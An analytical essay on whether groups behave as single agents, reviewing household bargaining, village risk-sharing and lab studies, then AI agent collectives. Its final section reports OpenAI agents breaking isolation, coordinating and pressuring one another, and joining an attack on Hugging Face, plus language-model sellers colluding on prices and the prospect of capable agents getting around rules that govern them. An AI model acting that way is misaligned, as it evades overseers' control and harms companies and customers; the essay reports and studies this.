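In the unitary model of the household, a couple maximizes one utility function with one shared budget, like Samuelson's family. Pollak explains that such a couple pools its unearned income, so its purchases depend on the total and not on who receives it. Economists prefer to test this with unearned income because a wage also affects how much income a spouse loses by staying at home. But unearned income is a small part of most family budgets, and Pollak thinks it has received more attention than its size deserves.

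The collective model assumes only that the couple's decisions are Pareto-efficient. The couple then maximizes

μ × (Alice's utility) + (1 − μ) × (Bob's utility)

where Alice's weight μ can depend on prices, on each person's income, and on anything else that affects their bargaining power, such as divorce law. If μ never changes, this is the unitary model.

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, found a way to tell the two models apart using spending data. Suppose that whenever a price rises, a consumer gets just enough extra income to afford her old basket. If she has a utility function, the effect of a small rise in the price of petrol on her purchases of peppers equals the effect of an equal rise in the price of peppers on her purchases of petrol. Economists call this property Slutsky symmetry.

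An efficient couple can violate Slutsky symmetry. Suppose Alice drives to work, so expensive petrol makes her job less worthwhile and weakens her position at home. A $1 rise in the price of petrol lowers her weight in the couple's decisions by three percentage points, and they buy two fewer peppers a month for each point she loses. The couple therefore buys six fewer peppers a month, on top of the usual effect of the price rise. The price of peppers doesn't affect her job, so raising it causes no matching change in how much petrol they buy.

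However, the collective model limits how symmetry can fail. The effect of good j's price on purchases of good i must have the form

sᵢⱼ + uᵢvⱼ

where sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ is the symmetric part, uᵢ is the effect of Alice's weight on purchases of good i, and vⱼ is the effect of good j's price on her weight. If losing weight makes the couple replace two peppers with two mushrooms, it must do so whichever price caused the loss.

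Browning and Chiappori applied both tests to Canadian surveys of household spending. Single people's spending was consistent with symmetry, but couples' spending was not. Couples also failed the test of income pooling, but their purchases were consistent with the collective model. We would expect this pattern if individuals have utility functions and couples bargain efficiently without fixing their weights.

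The second half of that conclusion is less secure than the first, because the collective model is more flexible and so harder to reject. With fewer than five goods, it places no limit on how symmetry can fail. Each additional member also adds a term like uᵢvⱼ, and once a group has as many members as there are goods, almost any pattern of purchases fits. The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem describes the same problem for whole markets.

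Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues (1994), in *Income and Outcomes*, had already used the collective model to estimate how Canadian couples without children divided their spending. The division depended on the partners' relative incomes, their relative ages and the couple's lifetime wealth. But the study assumed that couples are efficient, so it did not test whether they are.

Farming provides a more direct test of efficiency. In parts of Burkina Faso, husbands and wives farm separate plots. Christopher Udry found that households used much less labour and fertilizer on women's plots than on similar plots controlled by men in the same household and year. Since each extra bag of fertilizer adds less to the harvest than the last, moving some of it to the wife's plot would have produced more food in total. Udry estimated that such misallocation reduced output by about 6%. A husband could have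 lent his wife fertilizer in return for part of the extra crop, so these couples missed a gain that Soares would expect competent people to share.

### Paying the mother instead of the father

Couples in which the woman earns more may have different tastes from couples in which she earns less, so it is hard to learn much by comparing them. A change in British policy came closer to an experiment. Until 1977, the state supported children partly through a tax allowance, which usually raised the father's take-home pay. Between 1977 and 1979, it gradually replaced the allowance with a child benefit paid directly to the mother. The amount shifted from fathers to mothers was about 6% of an average family's spending.

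Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, compared family spending before and after the change. Families began to spend more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's.

This is a direct test of Wentworth's claim that the distribution of wealth is a hidden state. In the earlier market, Alice and Bob could respond differently to the same offer, with the same total holdings, depending on which of them was richer. The reform moved money from one parent to the other but left the family's total income roughly unchanged. A family with a utility function over its total purchases would have bought the same things as before.

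The result also shows that any agreement couples made when they married did not fix their weights for life. If it had, the mother would have used her new benefit to make up for the father's loss, and the clothing budget would have stayed the same. Few couples can have planned for this change in the law.

But other things changed in Britain in the late 1970s, including fashions and the price of clothes. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, Hotchkiss (2005) found that childless couples, whom the reform didn't affect, also began to spend relatively more on women's clothing. She concluded that the data could not rule out either bargaining or pooling.

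Jennifer Ward-Batts later examined a wider range of goods using data on individual households and found no similar shift among childless couples. Among families with children, her estimates imply that spending on women's clothing rose by about 22% and spending on men's clothing fell by about 43%. The share of income spent on toys rose, and the share spent on pipe tobacco and cigars fell. Fashion is a less likely explanation for changes in several goods at once, so the evidence on the whole favours bargaining.

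A second British reform produced less clear evidence. In 2003 the government split a tax credit that had usually come with the father's wages, and paid a large part of it to the child's main carer. By October, 87% of these payments to couples went to the woman. For a family with two children, the payment was worth about 8% of spending.

In *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption*, Fisher (2015) studied 3,757 couples with children. Fisher compared how spending changed in families where the father had low pay with how it changed in middle-income families, who received little or no tax credit.

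| | Estimated effect of the 2003 reform | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Women's clothing | +14.5% | No |
| Men's clothing | +4.7% | No |
| Gambling | −34% | Yes |
| Holidays | −27% | No |
| Home improvements | Very large increase | Yes |

Fisher suggests that clothes had become so cheap that couples no longer argued about them. He also found more spending on toys and musical instruments. He explains the shift from holidays to home improvements by the risk of separation, because a man who may leave can enjoy a holiday now but might not be there to enjoy a new kitchen.

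The estimate for home improvements is hard to trust. Fisher reports an increase of 108.6%, but his coefficient of 2.473 implies an increase of about 1,086% (e^2.473 − 1). Before the reform, the middle-income families spent an average of £7.89 a week on home improvements, with a standard deviation of £96.79, so a few expensive projects could have a large effect on the estimate. Fisher also tested many kinds of spending and used a correction that allows about a fifth of the positive findings to be false. The fall in gambling suggests bargaining, but the 2003 reform provides weaker evidence than the earlier one.

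The findings also vary between countries. Fisher cites a Brazilian study that found pooling, and studies from South Africa, Mexico and Côte d'Ivoire in which children benefited when women's bargaining position improved.

These tests have changed how economists measure inequality. If a household is treated as one agent, it makes little sense to ask which member is poor. *Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025) uses data on men's and women's clothing to estimate the share of adult spending that benefits women. Clothing is useful because we know who wears it, but surveys record it poorly. In Fisher's data, 62% of households bought no men's clothes in the week they were surveyed.

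### Do villagers insure one another?

Complete insurance would fix everyone's weights and so turn a group into one agent. Suppose Alice and Bob are farmers with logarithmic utility, and their agreement gives her a weight of 60%. In a normal year they grow 200 sacks of grain, so she eats 120 and he eats 80. If Bob's crop fails and the total falls to 140, she eats 84 and he eats 56. If Alice's crop fails instead and the total is again 140, they eat the same amounts, because what each person eats depends only on the total.

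Economists test this by estimating an equation like the following:

change in a household's consumption = β × (change in the village average) + γ × (change in its own income)

With full insurance, β is 1 and γ is 0. If each household spends what it earns, β is 0 and γ is 1. A household that relies on its own savings might also have a small γ, but its consumption wouldn't follow that of its neighbours.

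Robert Townsend (1994), in *Risk and Insurance in Village India*, applied the test to 40 households in each of three villages in southern India from 1975 to 1984. These villages had a lot of risk to share. In one, the standard deviation of profit from castor, a cash crop, was about as large as the average profit. In a separate review of incomes in developing countries, Townsend found that incomes within a village move together much less than people had assumed, so one family often has a good year when another has a bad one.

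Townsend's statistical tests rejected full insurance, but the villages came surprisingly close to it. Household consumption moved with the village average and responded little to a household's own income, sickness or unemployment. In one village, people without land were less well insured than their neighbours.

Townsend looked at consumption because families can protect each other in many ways, including gifts, loans and sales of cattle. Studying only one of these could make a well-insured village look badly insured. But the test can't show how people share risk, whether they do so deliberately, or whether the sharing is fair. An agreement that gave Alice 95% of the grain every year would pass as easily as one that gave her half.

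Errors in the data can also make insurance look better than it is. If half of the variation in recorded income is error, a true change in consumption of 28 rupees for every 100-rupee change in income will look like 14. Townsend corrected for this, but Martin Ravallion and Shubham Chaudhuri argued in 1997 that his measure of consumption still made the villages look too well insured.

Fafchamps and Shrinivas (2024), in *Intertemporal Risk Pooling in Village Economies*, repeated the test with newer and better data, which covered 1,296 households in 30 Indian villages every month from July 2010 to June 2015. Household spending moved almost one-for-one with the village average. When a household's own income fell by 100 rupees, its spending fell by only about 2 rupees, compared with 14 in Townsend's data. This effect is small, though the draft is inconsistent about whether it differs statistically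 from zero.

Studies of the older data found that people shared risk mainly within their own sub-caste. In the newer data, Fafchamps and Shrinivas found at least as much sharing across the whole village.

Fafchamps and Shrinivas also allowed for differences in how much risk people tolerate. In an efficient village, as in the syndicate described earlier, people who tolerate more risk should take a larger share of any gain or loss. They may also choose jobs whose pay rises and falls with the local economy. Their income and spending will then move together even with perfect insurance, so a test that assumes everyone has the same tolerance may wrongly reject perfect insurance. Fafchamps and Shrinivas found large differences in tolerance, but correcting for them hardly changed their results.

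The villages still differed from a single efficient agent in two ways. First, households in bad years spent more on food and less on other things than their usual habits would predict. Fafchamps and Shrinivas suggest that villagers may help their neighbours on condition that they spend the help on necessities. This would stop people from falsely claiming a bad harvest and spending the money on luxuries, but it would also leave recipients with a basket of goods they wouldn't have chosen.

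Second, villages did not seem to pool their savings. A household's spending rose slightly with its own cash and other liquid assets, whereas under full pooling it would have depended only on the village's total. Total village spending was also steadier than total village income, although villages held little liquid wealth and Fafchamps and Shrinivas found no outside loans or gifts that explained the difference. Part of the apparent insurance may therefore come from something missing from their data.

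Private information helps explain why insurance is incomplete in Thai villages. Cynthia Kinnan compared several explanations and found that people hiding part of their income fits the data better than people breaking their promises or working less hard once insured. Myerson and Satterthwaite identified the same kind of obstacle in bargaining.

Larger economies insure people against some losses but not others. John Cochrane found in 1991 that American households' consumption grew more slowly after a long illness or an involuntary job loss, but he could not reject the hypothesis that they were fully insured against strikes. Orazio Attanasio and Steven Davis found in 1996 that when the wages of one education group fell behind another's for years, its consumption fell behind too. Private contracts don't seem to have covered that risk, although it affected millions of people.

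### Groups in the laboratory

Experimenters can offer the same choices to groups and individuals and check whether their decisions fit a utility function. One way is to look for violations of the weak axiom and for longer cycles of decisions that contradict one another. *GARP for Kids* tests children this way and measures how serious their violations are with an index that Sydney Afriat developed.

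The index is the largest fraction of each budget we can count as available without finding a contradiction. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. In the earlier example where Alice ate mostly mushrooms and Bob mostly peppers, the pair could have spent 95% of their budget at each price to buy the basket they chose at the other price. They would score 0.95 and look like one person who makes small mistakes.

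Experiments that compare groups with individuals have often used gambles instead of baskets of goods. Many people prefer a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Economists call this pattern a common-ratio inconsistency. It violates expected utility theory because the second choice is the first with every probability divided by four.

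John Bone, John Hey and John Suckling looked for such inconsistencies in pairs of people who had to agree on a choice. In *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?* (1999), they report that pairs were inconsistent in almost the same way as individuals. With one exception, taking part in a pair didn't make people more consistent when they chose alone.

This result doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about markets, because Wentworth and Soares both assume that the members have utility functions and ask whether the group has one too. If the members' choices don't fit expected utility theory, the group's choices may not fit it either, even if the members reach a perfect agreement.

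Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016) separated the effects of discussion and voting. In some tasks, one gamble was clearly better than another, in the sense that it gave at least as good a chance of reaching every possible prize. Groups chose the worse gamble less often than individuals did, and both discussion and voting helped. Other tasks used the Allais paradox, which also tests the independence assumption but has no obviously correct answer. Discussion had no effect on those choices, and voting made groups depart further from expected utility theory.

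Majority voting can make groups err less often or more often than individuals, depending on whether most individuals would make the mistake. If 20% of people would choose the worse gamble, a majority of three people picked at random will choose it only 10% of the time. But if 60% of people would make some choice that conflicts with the theory, a majority of three will make it 65% of the time.

Groups may also follow their median member instead of maximizing a weighted sum of members' utilities. In *Group versus individual decision-making*, Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2009) studied a game in which one side gives money and a group on the other side decides how much to give back. When the group voted publicly without discussion, its choice did not differ systematically from the median member's own choice. This fits Black's theorem. A group that follows its median member can have a consistent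 ranking, but its choice wouldn't change if its most generous member became more generous.

### Choosing for people with different patience

Weighing everyone's interests can cause the opposite problem, because the average of several people's time preferences is present-biased. Jackson and Yariv note that experiments suggest people give substantial weight to everyone's total benefit when they make group decisions. For their 2014 paper, *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, they asked participants to act as planners and choose shared consumption streams for people with different discount factors.

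About three-quarters of the planners were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Roughly a third chose as if they simply added up everyone's utilities, and the others also seemed to care about how the benefits were distributed. The planners' choices could therefore look impulsive even though the preferences they combined were not impulsive.

This supports the theory's prediction about people who weigh everyone's interests afresh for each decision, but it doesn't show what the affected people would have agreed to themselves. With a binding contract made at the start, they could have shifted weight towards the patient members over time and avoided the reversals, as Millner and Heal describe.

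### Which agreements people manage to make

The Indian villages come closest to a single agent, at least in how they respond to one family's bad year. Their residents face the same kinds of loss repeatedly, can often see each other's fields, and expect to remain neighbours, so they are able to reach an understanding in advance and have reason to. This is good evidence for Soares's view, and for Wentworth and Lorell's, because the villagers come close to the result of complete contracts without writing them.

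British couples had the same advantages, but the child benefit reform was a single event that few of them could have foreseen. Their response fits Wentworth's 2019 account better, since their purchases depended on who held the money. The Canadian couples fall in between, because their choices were efficient but did not reflect fixed weights. The farmers in Burkina Faso failed to share even a gain that recurred every season. We may be able to predict how one of the Indian villages will respond to a poor harvest without knowing whose crop failed, but predicting what a couple will do with a new benefit probably requires knowing who receives it.

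## Collections of AI agents

Soares's argument should apply best to highly capable AI, because people who fail to share a gain may lack the skill, time or trust to do so. He expects that AI systems powerful enough to end the present period of acute danger from AI would not pass up free resources. If he is right, a population of such systems would find ways to share its gains and act as one agent, even if its members began with different goals. People could not then count on the members to keep each other in check.

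Other researchers treat the collective as something people can design. In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a model in which superintelligent abilities come from many systems that each do a bounded task, with no single all-purpose agent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues build on this idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) and suggest that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures, and another analyse the trend.

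AI agents could form a group agent, as List and Pettit think a company does, or deal with each other through prices, as traders do. Tomašev and colleagues think keeping the collective safe is more like governing than like giving one machine the right values. They propose rules for the agents' market, safeguards on each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Soares's argument implies that capable agents would have a reason to get around any of these rules that stopped them from sharing a gain.

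A group of AI agents can test this argument only if its members have different goals. Tomašev and colleagues note that AI agents may be copies of one model, which reduces conflict within the group. Copies with the same goal can act as one agent without bargaining. But copies can also have different goals, since a user can tell one to buy at a low price and another to sell at a high price.

### Whether a single model has consistent preferences

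Soares, Wentworth and Lorell all assume that each member of a group has a utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 23 language models have one. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked the models to choose between pairs of them. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

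The models could answer only "A" or "B", so a single answer could not show whether a model had no ranking of the two options or ranked them equally. Thornley's shutdown proposal depends on that distinction. However, if a model left many pairs unranked, its choices should be harder to fit with one ranking, and a utility function fitted the larger models' choices better than the smaller models'.

These models faced no consequences for their answers. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. When the models chose between two questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. Some models strongly favoured an option because of its position on the page, which also produces circular preferences. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25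 for professional tasks, and the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Wang and colleagues also found that models from different companies preferred similar kinds of questions. The median correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.79. Agents that look independent may therefore share some preferences from the start.

A model's ranking of outcomes may be consistent but have little influence on what the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance.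 Telling the models to try hard produced the better work 76.8% of the time, so they had room to improve.

If a model won't work harder for an outcome, it may not bargain for it either. An agent's instructions are probably a better guide to its goals in a market than its answers to hypothetical questions. But models can also be inconsistent when they act for someone else. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested six models on judging flights, apartments and hotels from a description of a person's tastes. The models' judgments of single items and of pairs of offers did not fit one utility function.

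### Agents that share a goal

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups of ten agents that had to name whole numbers adding up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know the size of the group, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 104, agents who all name the same number can reach 100 or 110 but not 104. They have to name different numbers to reach it. For example, four could name 11 and the other six could name 10.

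One of Riedl's tests asks whether the group as a whole predicts its own future better than its members do separately:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(X₁₀,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)]

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t, Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess, and I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces our uncertainty about B. A positive S means the total contains information about the next round that the separate guesses do not. For example, if a result depends only on whether two coins match, we can work it out from both coins but learn nothing about it from either one alone.

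Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. A third of the groups received only the rules, a third also received individual personalities, and a third received both plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. S was positive on average in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the test at the 5% level, so the evidence depends on the pooled results.

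Another measure was how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. It was clearly positive when the agents were told to think about each other and close to zero otherwise. Riedl concludes that a prompt can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group. But the groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends using tests like these to check claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts. The tests are useful for that purpose, but they measure coordination rather than preferences. All ten agents wanted to hit the target, so they had nothing to bargain over.

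A much larger group formed in July 2026, without anyone planning it, among OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

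Cotra (2026) says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents were often eager to help each other even when their own tasks didn't benefit. Several gave up their own attempts early so that the others could learn something. This resembles Soares's example, in which Bob sacrifices a dollar.

Shared training explains the agents' coordination more simply than a bargain between them does. According to Greenblatt (2026), most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model, and roughly 5% came from another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also had similar tasks, so a discovery by one could help many others. But Cotra reports that they often pressured each other to make sacrifices, which would hardly have been necessary if every agent had cared only about the group. The incident is strong evidence that near-copies can coordinate on a large scale, but only weak evidence about what agents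 with conflicting goals would do.

### Traders with opposing goals

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, using copies of the same model with opposing goals as 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each trader was told only its own value or cost. These amounts ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, so the competitive price was $2.00 and the possible gains from trade totaled $7.50 a round. Each market ran for five rounds, and the table shows averages over ten repetitions.

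| Traders | Share of possible gains, first round | Share of possible gains, last round | Lowest share in any round | Typical distance of prices from $2, first and last rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 36% | 40 cents, 31 cents |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 79% | 55 cents, 23 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 58% | 49 cents, 56 cents |
| People, in Smith's experiment | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 24 cents, 7 cents |

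In its worst round, the GPT-5.4 market left about $4.80 of the $7.50 in possible gains unclaimed. Its traders usually improved on the best offer by one cent and waited for someone else to give way. Closing a $2 gap this way takes about 200 turns, and a round had at most 300. Gode and Sunder's random programs captured close to 100% of the possible gains in their own markets when they couldn't trade at a loss. The two experiments had different rules, but random traders at least don't hold out for a better price.

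Holding out seems to have been mostly poor judgment here, because a trader who never trades earns nothing. It can be shrewd, as it was when Alice and Bob each shaded their price for the jar of peppers. GPT-5.4 agents also made the opposite mistake of conceding too much. When the other side made the first offer, they almost always countered first with the worst price they could accept, which left them no profit.

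This is direct evidence about how well the models bargain, and it shows that copies of a model can miss gains when their goals conflict. It is weaker evidence about Soares's prediction, which concerns agents that bargain well. The smallest model did best, but Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to test the effect of size. Later models may also trade better than these.

Markets of language models can also make predictable errors. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes simulated markets for an asset with a fundamental value of 14. On average, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back. An observer who knew the value could have expected the fall, so the price was not epistemically efficient relative to that observer. Mixing different models reduced the overpricing in some markets, but other mixed markets were about as overpriced as those containing only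 the more bubble-prone model.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Two sellers who avoid undercutting each other act more like one firm. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarizes experiments by Sara Fish and colleagues, in which language-model sellers reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected the result. Prices also rose when the experimenters inserted concerns about a price war into the models' reasoning.

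Repeated dealing can support such prices without a contract, just as it supported Alice and Bob's daily favours. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day at a high price and $6 at the competitive price. A seller who undercuts the other earns $14 for one day, after which both charge the competitive price forever. Keeping the price high is worthwhile only for a seller whose discount factor is at least one half, so one impatient seller can end the arrangement. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They varied patience by telling agents to maximize profit over longer or shorter periods.

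| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a simple program that keeps learning from trial and error | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
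| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The price increase shrank by more than half when the sellers differed in patience, but hardly changed when they differed in model size. This suggests that compatible goals matter more here than equal ability. The impatient seller's behaviour also leaves both sellers with less than they could earn. In the example, both would earn $10 today instead of $6 if a contract bound them to the high price, so even a seller who cared only about today would sign it. The contract would leave the sellers' customers worse off.

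High prices alone do not prove that sellers are cooperating. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how each seller would respond if another undercut its price. If sellers would not retaliate, prices may be high only because the agents have misread the market. Struski and colleagues add that language models may fail to reach competitive prices even when they are not colluding.

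Keppo and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their agents came within 5% of the correct prices for a monopolist and for sellers who meet only once. Patient pairs also charged more than impatient ones, which confusion about the market would not easily explain. But Keppo and colleagues judged collusion by its effect on prices, so the evidence that the sellers were enforcing an agreement is less direct.

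### Agents that can make agreements

The agents in the auction and pricing experiments could only name prices, whereas Soares's argument relies on side payments, contracts or trust. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how personal assistants might use side payments. Suppose Bob's assistant could get a hotel room that is worth $50 to Bob and $80 to Alice. If Bob's assistant gives up the room for $65, both users are $15 better off. The assistants could pay each other in a special currency, which Bob's assistant could save for a request that matters more to Bob.

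Such payments would capture many gains but would not remove path dependence. An assistant that had earned a lot of currency could outbid others later, so the group's choices would still depend on how its wealth was distributed. The paper also cites early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, so even if the assistants wasted nothing, the weight the group gave to Alice's wishes could depend on which assistant she could afford.

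A more direct test of the contract argument would give two agents John's and David's tastes in pizza and let them sign binding contracts before any offers arrive. Experimenters could then see whether the agents gave up their vetoes and whether their later choices fit one utility function. Running the test with both copies of one model and unrelated models would help separate the effects of bargaining skill from those of shared training. Experimenters could also let some agents read each other's programs, as in program equilibrium, but not sign contracts, to see whether reading the programs made up for the lack of a contract.

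Designers may not always want agents to reach agreements. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could weaken collusion by restricting data sharing and encouraging firms to use different algorithms. The same measures could make it harder for Alice's and Bob's assistants to agree about the hotel room. A designer who wants assistants to share gains but sellers to compete must therefore decide which agents may make agreements, and about what.
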